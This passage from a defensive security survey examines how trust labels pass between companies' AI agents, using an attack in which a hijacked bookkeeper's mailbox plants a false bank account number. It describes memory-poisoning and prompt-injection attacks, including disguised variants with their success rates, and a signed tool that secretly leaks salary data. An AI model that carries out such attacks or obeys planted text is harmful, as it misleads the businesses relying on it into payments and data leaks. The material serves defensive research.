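A receiver can then verify up to 50 such steps and see what each handler reported, but a chain can be valid even if its reports are inaccurate. Andersen and colleagues describe a report as "more akin to testimony by a verifiable party than to hard evidence", because no later handler can repeat the original check. They leave each receiver to decide, under its local policy, whether to accept a report, and they warn that even trusted handlers may be compromised, miss unsafe content or authenticate messages badly.

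Microsoft 365 adds the missing list by letting an administrator name the services whose seals the organisation will trust. Microsoft's *Configure trusted ARC sealers* explains that legitimate services sometimes alter messages in transit, which makes all three tests fail. In one Microsoft example, a message whose DKIM signature fails still passes authentication because the service that altered it is on the list. The arrangement has the same parts as the bank-details example: a signature, a trusted-source list and a policy. The forwarder's report serves as the upstream label.

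Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Pass*, measured how forwarding fails in practice. They opened accounts at 16 email providers, set up lists on four mailing-list services, and sent genuine and spoofed messages through combinations of forwarder and recipient. They counted an attack as successful if a spoofed message reached the inbox of one of their own accounts without a warning. They found several permissive settings that reinforced one another:

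- All 16 providers let users exempt at least some domains from DMARC's decisions.
- Ten providers let users forward mail to any address without the recipient's confirmation.
- Gmail, Outlook and Mail.ru relaxed their checks for some mail that large providers had forwarded.

The first setting is based on the assumption that a user who makes an exemption bears the risk alone. This is reasonable unless the account forwards its mail, in which case the exemption also affects someone who never agreed to it. In one of the attacks, a spoofed message failed the forwarder's check, but a user's exemption let it through. Gmail then delivered the message despite a second failed check, because it treated forwarding by a large provider, in this case Outlook, as a sign that the message was safe.

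Many domains authorise a large provider's servers to send their mail, and at six providers an attacker could impersonate those domains by forwarding mail through the same servers. Over 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains were vulnerable, as were 32% of US .gov domains. The attack worked even against domains that had asked receivers to reject mail that failed authentication, except for a small set that Outlook specially protected. Liu and colleagues conclude that the party with the weakest settings commonly determines whether an email counts as authentic, much as the weakest of five upstream agents dominates the calculation above.

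In another of the attacks, Zoho misread the ARC records that Fastmail attached to forwarded mail, so it accepted spoofed messages that had failed SPF and DMARC. This was a software error rather than a permissive policy, and it most resembles the case where sender and receiver give a label different meanings.

At least one of these weaknesses has been used in a real attack. When a domain's owner asks for no action on messages that fail DMARC, some mailing lists accept those messages and resend them in a form that passes. Someone used this to distribute phishing messages at the researchers' institution, which partly prompted the study.

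The figures describe email before the providers responded. Gmail, Hushmail and Zoho fixed the problems reported to them, and Microsoft and Apple's iCloud fixed some of theirs. Runbox did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability and thought it was enough to monitor accounts after complaints. Liu and colleagues point out that recipients of spoofed mail cannot fix these problems themselves. A customer is in the same position when a supplier's endorsement rule is too loose.

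The comparison with agents is limited because email authentication concerns who sent a message, while an integrity label determines whether data may steer an action. In most of the attacks, the attacker also had an account at the forwarder and could set the exemption, whereas the supplier's own deployer wrote the rule about known addresses. An agent service that let each user decide what to endorse would be a closer match.

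Adams and Levine, who work on email standards, recommended in *Concluding the ARC Experiment* (2025) that mail operators stop deploying ARC or relying on it between unrelated senders and receivers. They repeated the recommendation in April 2026 in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, an Internet Engineering Task Force working-group draft that would take effect only if approved. The draft would carry the experiment's lessons into DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM.

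## Ways to limit reliance on upstream policies

A customer can add its own checks to limit the harm from a supplier's loose endorsement rule, even though it cannot change the rule itself. Most of these checks take away some of the supplier's privacy or make things less convenient for the customer, and several protect only against particular failures.

### Sending origins instead of verdicts

In the attack through the bookkeeper's mailbox, the supplier's message carried a verdict, the label "trusted", and the customer never saw the evidence behind it. The supplier could send that evidence as a list of facts:

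- The account number came from an email sent from the bookkeeper's address.
- The supplier's monitor endorsed it under the rule for known contacts.
- The finance agent copied it unchanged.

The customer can then work out its own label. Let R(x) be the set of origins that the supplier reports for a value x, and let O be the set of origins that the customer accepts for bank details. The customer labels x trusted only if

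R(x) ⊆ O

If O contains only the supplier's finance system, a number from an email fails this test even if the supplier endorsed it. The test also avoids the problem with the union in the previous section, where the customer's accepted origins grew with those of every agent it believed.

This helps when the supplier is honest but permissive, or means something different by "trusted", but not when the supplier lies about origins or its software fails to record one. The customer still relies on the supplier to report what happened, but no longer to judge the risk.

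Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, designed a policy language that can express such rules. In their main example, an agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. A function called Sanitize selects the approved fields, and the policy includes this line:

`origin report_body {via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize}`

The body the agent passes to Send must be a result of Sanitize. The agent refers to stored values by identifiers, so the monitor can look up which call produced each one. Text from any other tool fails the check, even if it is identical to a Sanitize result.

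A policy can also list operations that preserve an origin, such as copying. A value then has origin p if p produced it directly, or if a listed operation produced it from exactly one earlier value that has origin p. Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the monitor's test matches this definition.

The line above checks only the last producer before Send, so an attacker could get the agent to run Sanitize on text from another source and the result would pass. A second rule, requiring Sanitize's input to come from the tool that reads the report, blocked this attack and still allowed all six legitimate call orders. Similarly, a rule that account numbers must come from the supplier's finance agent would have passed the attacker's number, so the customer also needs a rule about what that agent read.

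Agenra's monitor can check producers because it has access to every call in one application. The customer, however, would have to apply its rules to the producers that the supplier reports. multi-CaMeL passes a record of dependencies along with each value, but only between agents that belong to the same tree and all run its interpreter.

Agenra also lets a policy specify the only lookup that may supply a value. Alice's address must match the one returned by a designated directory, and if the directory later returns a different address, the agent cannot send the report at all during that task. A customer could likewise require an account number to match the supplier's entry in a register it trusts. The monitor would still follow the register if someone had falsified it.

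Such policies need upkeep, and a change that seems to loosen one can break a legitimate task by letting an early call use up a permission that a later call needs. Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for such breakage and tried it on 51 policy changes they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 changes that kept every workflow working and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report kept every workflow working but also allowed it to be sent a second time.

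### The cost of revealing sources

A customer who sees a full list of origins can learn a lot about the supplier's business. In this case, the customer would learn that an outside bookkeeper handles the supplier's accounts and that the finance agent acts on emailed changes. Anyone who obtained the record would also know which mailbox to attack. A purchasing agent's sources might reveal its other suppliers or a negotiation in progress.

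The supplier could report broad classes of origin, such as "internal finance system", "outside email" and "public web page". This hides the bookkeeper's name, but the customer can no longer distinguish the bookkeeper from a stranger. That hardly matters for bank details, because the customer should not accept an emailed account number from either, but it might want to accept a delivery date from the bookkeeper and reject one from a stranger.

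Alternatively, the customer could send its rule to the supplier, whose monitor would report only whether the number satisfies it, much as Wu and Gong's departments answer yes or no about their own data. This applies the customer's standard without revealing the supplier's sources. But the customer cannot check the answer, so it gains less than it would from the list.

### Letting each party relax only its own restrictions

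A confidentiality label that only lists permitted readers does not record who set the restrictions, so an upstream agent with the right to declassify its own data might also release a customer's data. The decentralized label model, which Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov introduced in 1997, avoids this by keeping a separate reader list for each owner of the data. A person may read the data only if every owner's list includes them, and each owner can relax only its own list.

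Suppose the supplier's agent draws up a production plan from the customer's confidential sales forecast and the supplier's own costs:

| Step | Customer's list | Supplier's list | Who may read the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent creates the plan | Customer, supplier | Customer, supplier, haulier | Customer, supplier |
| The supplier adds a packaging firm | Customer, supplier | Customer, supplier, haulier, packaging firm | Customer, supplier |
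| The customer adds the haulier | Customer, supplier, haulier | Customer, supplier, haulier, packaging firm | Customer, supplier, haulier |

In the second row, the supplier's decision has no effect because the customer has not agreed to it. If the whole plan used a single list, the supplier could have let the packaging firm read the customer's forecast.

The same principle can apply to integrity if each value's label lists the parties that still consider it untrusted, and an endorsement removes only the endorser's own name. The bookkeeper's email starts with the label {supplier, customer}. The supplier's endorsement reduces this to {customer}, and the customer's account tool refuses any value whose label still names the customer. The customer then has to decide for itself whether to trust the number, and it needs some evidence to do so.

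Labels like these grow with the number of owners, and if a plan is built from ten customers' forecasts, all ten must agree before anyone new can read it. The rules also work only in software that applies them, so once the supplier has the forecast, a program that ignores labels can send it anywhere.

### Intersecting policies along a chain

Intersection can limit what agents in a chain may do. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, state the usual rule for delegated authority. If Cⱼ is the set of operations that one agent passes to the next at step j, the authority D of the last agent satisfies

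D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

If a customer's main agent can read invoices and change account records, but passes on only the right to read invoices, the next agent cannot change records. Like MAPL, this restricts only which actions an agent can take, so it would have allowed the payments agent's update in the bank-details attack.

If messages report origins, the customer can intersect those as well. It would accept a value only if its own policy and every upstream policy accept the value's origin. Suppose the supplier accepts its finance system and any known email address, and the customer accepts its own finance staff and the supplier's finance system. Then

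{finance system, known addresses} ∩ {finance staff, finance system} = {finance system}

A permissive policy anywhere in the chain now adds nothing to what the customer accepts, while a strict one can remove something.

If every policy in a chain must accept an origin, long chains may reject too many legitimate ones. If four policies each accept 90% of legitimate origins, and their omissions are independent, only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% get through. Companies must also use the same names for origins. If one calls a source "finance system" and the other calls it "accounts database", their lists have no origin in common and a person must handle every update, which gives both companies a reason to loosen their rules.

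### Requiring independent endorsers

A customer can also require more than one party to vouch for a value, so that no single permissive policy is enough. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, built a monitor with such a rule for an agent's own memory. When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor proceeds as follows:

1. It identifies the value that matters most, such as the account to be paid, and finds any untrusted memories that support it.
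2. If there are none, it allows the action.
3. Otherwise, it counts the independent trusted parties that vouch for the value, and allows the action if there are at least two.
4. If there are fewer, it looks for a fresh approval from the user. The approval covers one tool, value and amount, and works once.
5. Without an approval, it blocks the action.

Two parties count as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, different administrators and no shared source of data. A company's own supplier register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from one vendor would not.

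The monitor counts endorsers only if it finds untrusted memory at step 2, so it skips the count if the customer has already labelled the supplier's number trusted. To avoid this, the customer would have to treat each upstream endorsement as one vote and keep the number untrusted until it had enough votes. Louck does not cover memory that several agents share, so applying the rule between companies is an extension.

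The potential gain is large. In the earlier calculation with five upstream agents, one endorsed 50% of hostile inputs and the others 1%, and at least one endorsement got through 52% of the time. If the attacker makes the same false claim to all five and the customer requires two endorsements, the probability falls to

1 − 0.5 × 0.99⁴ − (0.5 × 0.99⁴ + 0.5 × 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³) ≈ 2.0%

The subtracted terms are the probabilities of no endorsement and of exactly one. The calculation assumes the agents make mistakes independently. If two of them read the same mailbox, a single break-in could produce both endorsements.

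Louck tested this by letting an attacker control some of the trusted parties, with three models:

| Parties the attacker controls | Endorsers required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent parties | 2 | 67% |
| Two parties that share a domain, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two parties that share a domain, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent parties | 3 | 0% |

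The monitor therefore needs information about which parties depend on each other. This is hard to get when the parties are separate companies, because a supplier may not know which data provider its bookkeeper uses.

#### What the proofs and tests establish

Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model can reach. The model has three memory entries, at most two sessions and a threshold of two endorsers. The checker found attacks on monitors that rely on a memory's content or on links that rewriting can break, and on a version that did not record origins when it stored data. It found no violation of the endorser rule in 3,270 reachable states.

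This last result is nearly true by construction, since the monitor allows an action exactly when the action satisfies the security property. The check still rules out mistakes in other steps, such as a rewrite that changes an entry's authority. Louck also used the checker to show that each step preserves a stronger condition, but the extension to any number of entries and sessions relies on a hand-written argument.

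In the main tests, eight models released in 2024 and 2025 faced a direct attack and three disguised ones. The disguised attacks hid the text's untrusted origin by having the agent summarise it, passing it through a trusted tool, or planting several copies to fake agreement. With no defence, direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time and disguised ones 68%. A defence modelled on MemLineage stopped direct attacks but let through 47% of disguised ones. With the endorser rule, none of 192 attempts of each kind succeeded, and the agent still completed every legitimate action that had enough endorsers.

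These results assume that the monitor records every origin correctly, which is the hard part when data moves between companies. In a separate test, recording origins was enough to block the attacks, but without counting endorsers, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77% because useful outside data was blocked too. Louck did not measure how often two independent sources exist in practice. When they don't, the user has to approve the action.

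#### PerMIT and shared endorsements

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and treats as trusted only what the user typed or confirmed. For everything else in the agent's memory, the main model receives an identifier instead of the content. Before a value can leave memory or reach a sensitive tool, a person or a second language model reviews the exact value and accepts or rejects it.

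When many users share memory, PerMIT counts these decisions. Once enough distinct identities have endorsed an entry for a particular tool, other users can use it there without confirming it themselves. Each identity counts once per entry. A qualifying rejection stops the entry from gaining this status until later reviewers settle the dispute.

The Lean proofs cover only the single-user part, while the shared-memory results have pen-and-paper proofs. In experiments with up to 90 agents, no directly planted attack reached shared status. Requiring distinct identities is weaker than requiring independent sources, though, because many honest agents could endorse the same false web page. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that honest reviewers can accept poisoned entries and calculate the risk under stated assumptions.

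PerMIT's approvals also last longer than those in Louck's design. An approval covers an exact value and a tool, but not the purpose or the other arguments. If a clerk approved an account number for one supplier, the agent could later use the same tool to enter that number in another supplier's record without asking again.

Jiang and colleagues object to one of Louck's comparisons. Louck reports that a defence in the style of CaMeL and FIDES failed as often as no defence, but the version tested treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted. Its failures are therefore weak evidence of how a deployment that keeps labels on its memories would perform. Louck calls the test setting the best case for such systems because they assume a clean memory, but it removes the labels they would use to block the attack. The objection is sound, but it does not affect the results for the endorser rule.

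### Narrowing what a message can contain

An upstream agent has less influence if its message can take only a few values. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) applies this idea within one agent. To inspect untrusted data, the agent starts a temporary copy of itself, which reads the data and returns an answer in a fixed format with a closed set of allowed values. The software then discards the copy, and the original conversation keeps its labels.

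The format limits what the answer can contain but does not guarantee that it is true. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a malicious copy can still choose a false value from the allowed set, so the deployer has to decide separately whether to treat the answer as trusted. For bank details, a format that accepts any valid account number would have accepted the attacker's. A format limited to "details changed" or "no change" would have kept out all account numbers, but the customer's staff would then have had to get the number another way.

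When data is missing a label, APPA also marks its trust level or reader list "unknown" and lets the agent continue until an action depends on that value. The monitor then assigns a label using a procedure the deployer has approved, which cannot assign more trust than a preset maximum. If no procedure applies, the check fails. A customer could treat its suppliers' labels in the same way, ignoring them for routine reading and running its own check before an agent changes an account.

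Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 test runs with APPA's protections on, and agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks. These results depend on the policies the researchers wrote for the tests.

### Limiting what signed software can disclose

An upstream party may supply software instead of a message. For example, a customer might install a supplier's signed tool with hidden code that leaks data. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a defence that doesn't depend on the tool's code being trustworthy.

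Their example is a tool that extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. The service is allowed to receive financial data but not personnel data. The tool first handles a salary sheet for another purpose and secretly keeps a copy. When it later processes an invoice, it adds the salary sheet to the request it sends to the service. The tool's signature is valid and the service is an allowed destination, so neither check stops the leak.

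Under their method, which they call germline execution, the customer's software does the following:

1. It verifies the tool's signature and starts a clean process that loads the tool but never receives user data.
2. For each call, it groups the possible destinations by which pieces of data they may see.
3. It makes a temporary copy of the clean process for each group and gives the copy only the data that every destination in the group may see.
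4. It delivers requests to a destination only from that destination's copy.
5. It discards the copies after the call. Anything the tool needs to remember goes into separate storage with its own restrictions.

The copy that contacts the text-extraction service receives the invoice but has never had the salary sheet. The hidden code still runs, but it has no salary data to add.

Aun and colleagues compared their method with MCPGuard-Dynamic, a Meta defence that restricts which files and destinations a tool can reach. MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted server but let the salary-sheet attack through in every trial, because the destination was allowed. Across 153 attack runs, they detected no disclosures with their method, while the alternatives allowed disclosures in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

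They also prove that each destination's requests depend only on data it is allowed to see, provided that the copies are properly isolated and the original process holds no user data. The proof does not cover information leaked through timing. The customer must run the software itself, so the method cannot control an agent on the supplier's servers. It also limits only disclosure, so it does not stop a harmful command sent to an allowed destination.

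### Attesting which software and policy ran

When an agent runs on the supplier's servers, the customer may want evidence that the promised controls were running. A signed declaration such as the Nucleus profile does not provide this evidence, because the host could sign the rules and then ignore them. Hardware attestation provides stronger evidence. A processor isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the computer and uses a protected key to sign a hash of the software loaded into it. The customer compares that hash with the one it expects.

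In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) place an agent in one such virtual machine and its monitor in another. All the agent's network and file requests pass through the monitor's machine, so the policy stays in force even if the agent takes over its own machine completely. Attestation shows which monitor software started and which agent machine it is paired with. Network throughput fell by 51% to 70% in their prototype, but they expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks.

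A hash is useful only to someone who knows what it stands for. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that each kind of hardware or software produces evidence in its own format. In this system, the evidence identifies a small program that can check it. The verifier runs the program in isolation and reports the program's hash with the result, so the recipient can decide whether to trust the checking program as well.

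One of these programs is for Kata, software that runs containers (packaged applications) inside virtual machines. It reports which container images and commands the machine's policy allows, whereas an existing verifier gives only a hash of the policy. A similar program for an AI agent's policy could show the customer the supplier's endorsement rules.

Attestation would not improve the rules. Abdollahi and colleagues state that it does not prove an agent honest, and they trust the user to choose the right policy. In the bank-details attack, the processor could correctly attest that the supplier's monitor ran unmodified and applied its rule for known contacts. Someone at the customer would still have to read the rule and object to it. The supplier would also have to disclose its policy, and both companies would need to agree on a new expected hash after every software update.

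### Withdrawing trust when an upstream agent's state changes

A sound policy can become unsafe after an attack on an upstream agent. Khan and Syed's model, Agent-ZTA, separates the authority an agent has received from the subset it may currently use. A monitor recalculates that subset at each request, using reports about the security of the other agents in the chain.

Khan and Syed's main property applies after a report that an upstream agent's state has changed. If the policy treats that agent as relevant to an operation and forbids the operation in the agent's new state, the monitor denies it at the next request, even if the downstream agent's own credentials are still valid. In one of their examples, a downstream agent loses the right to write, but not the right to read, after a report that an upstream agent's security has degraded. The monitor also denies requests when reports that the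 policy requires are missing or outdated.

If a downstream agent reads something hostile, the monitor can also restrict the task that depends on it without restricting the same parent's unrelated tasks.

If the supplier discovered the break-in and reported it, the customer's agent could stop accepting new account numbers while it continued to process delivery dates. The model does not include a way to detect such a problem, so someone has to discover it first. Restrictions apply only to later requests, so they don't reverse a payment the agent has already made or correct a record it has already changed. Khan and Syed present worked examples but no experiments.

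### Which remedies would have stopped the payment

In the attack through the bookkeeper's mailbox, the remedies would have had these effects:

| Remedy | Would it have stopped the first payment? |
|---|---|
| Reporting origins | Yes, if the customer does not accept emailed account numbers |
| Separate endorsements for each party | Yes, until the customer endorsed the number itself |
| Intersecting permitted actions | No, every policy allowed the update |
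| Intersecting accepted origins | Yes, because the customer's policy excludes email |
| Two independent endorsers | Yes, if the second did not rely on the bookkeeper's email |
| A fixed message format | Only if the format excluded account numbers |
| Isolating data from signed software | No, it limits disclosure |
| Attesting the supplier's policy | No, unless someone read the rule and objected |
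| Withdrawing trust after an incident | Only if someone had already reported the break-in |

Reporting origins is the easiest effective remedy when the supplier is honest, but it fails if the attacker controls the finance agent and can invent an origin. A second endorser still helps in that case, because the attacker would also have to deceive someone outside the supplier. A second endorser is especially suitable for bank details, since suppliers rarely change accounts and a wrong payment is hard to recover. A phone call to a number already on file would count as the second endorsement, as it did when the sales agent sent the new number.

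An automated alternative is to use an outside firm that matches accounts to their holders, provided the supplier agrees in advance to let the firm see its account number.
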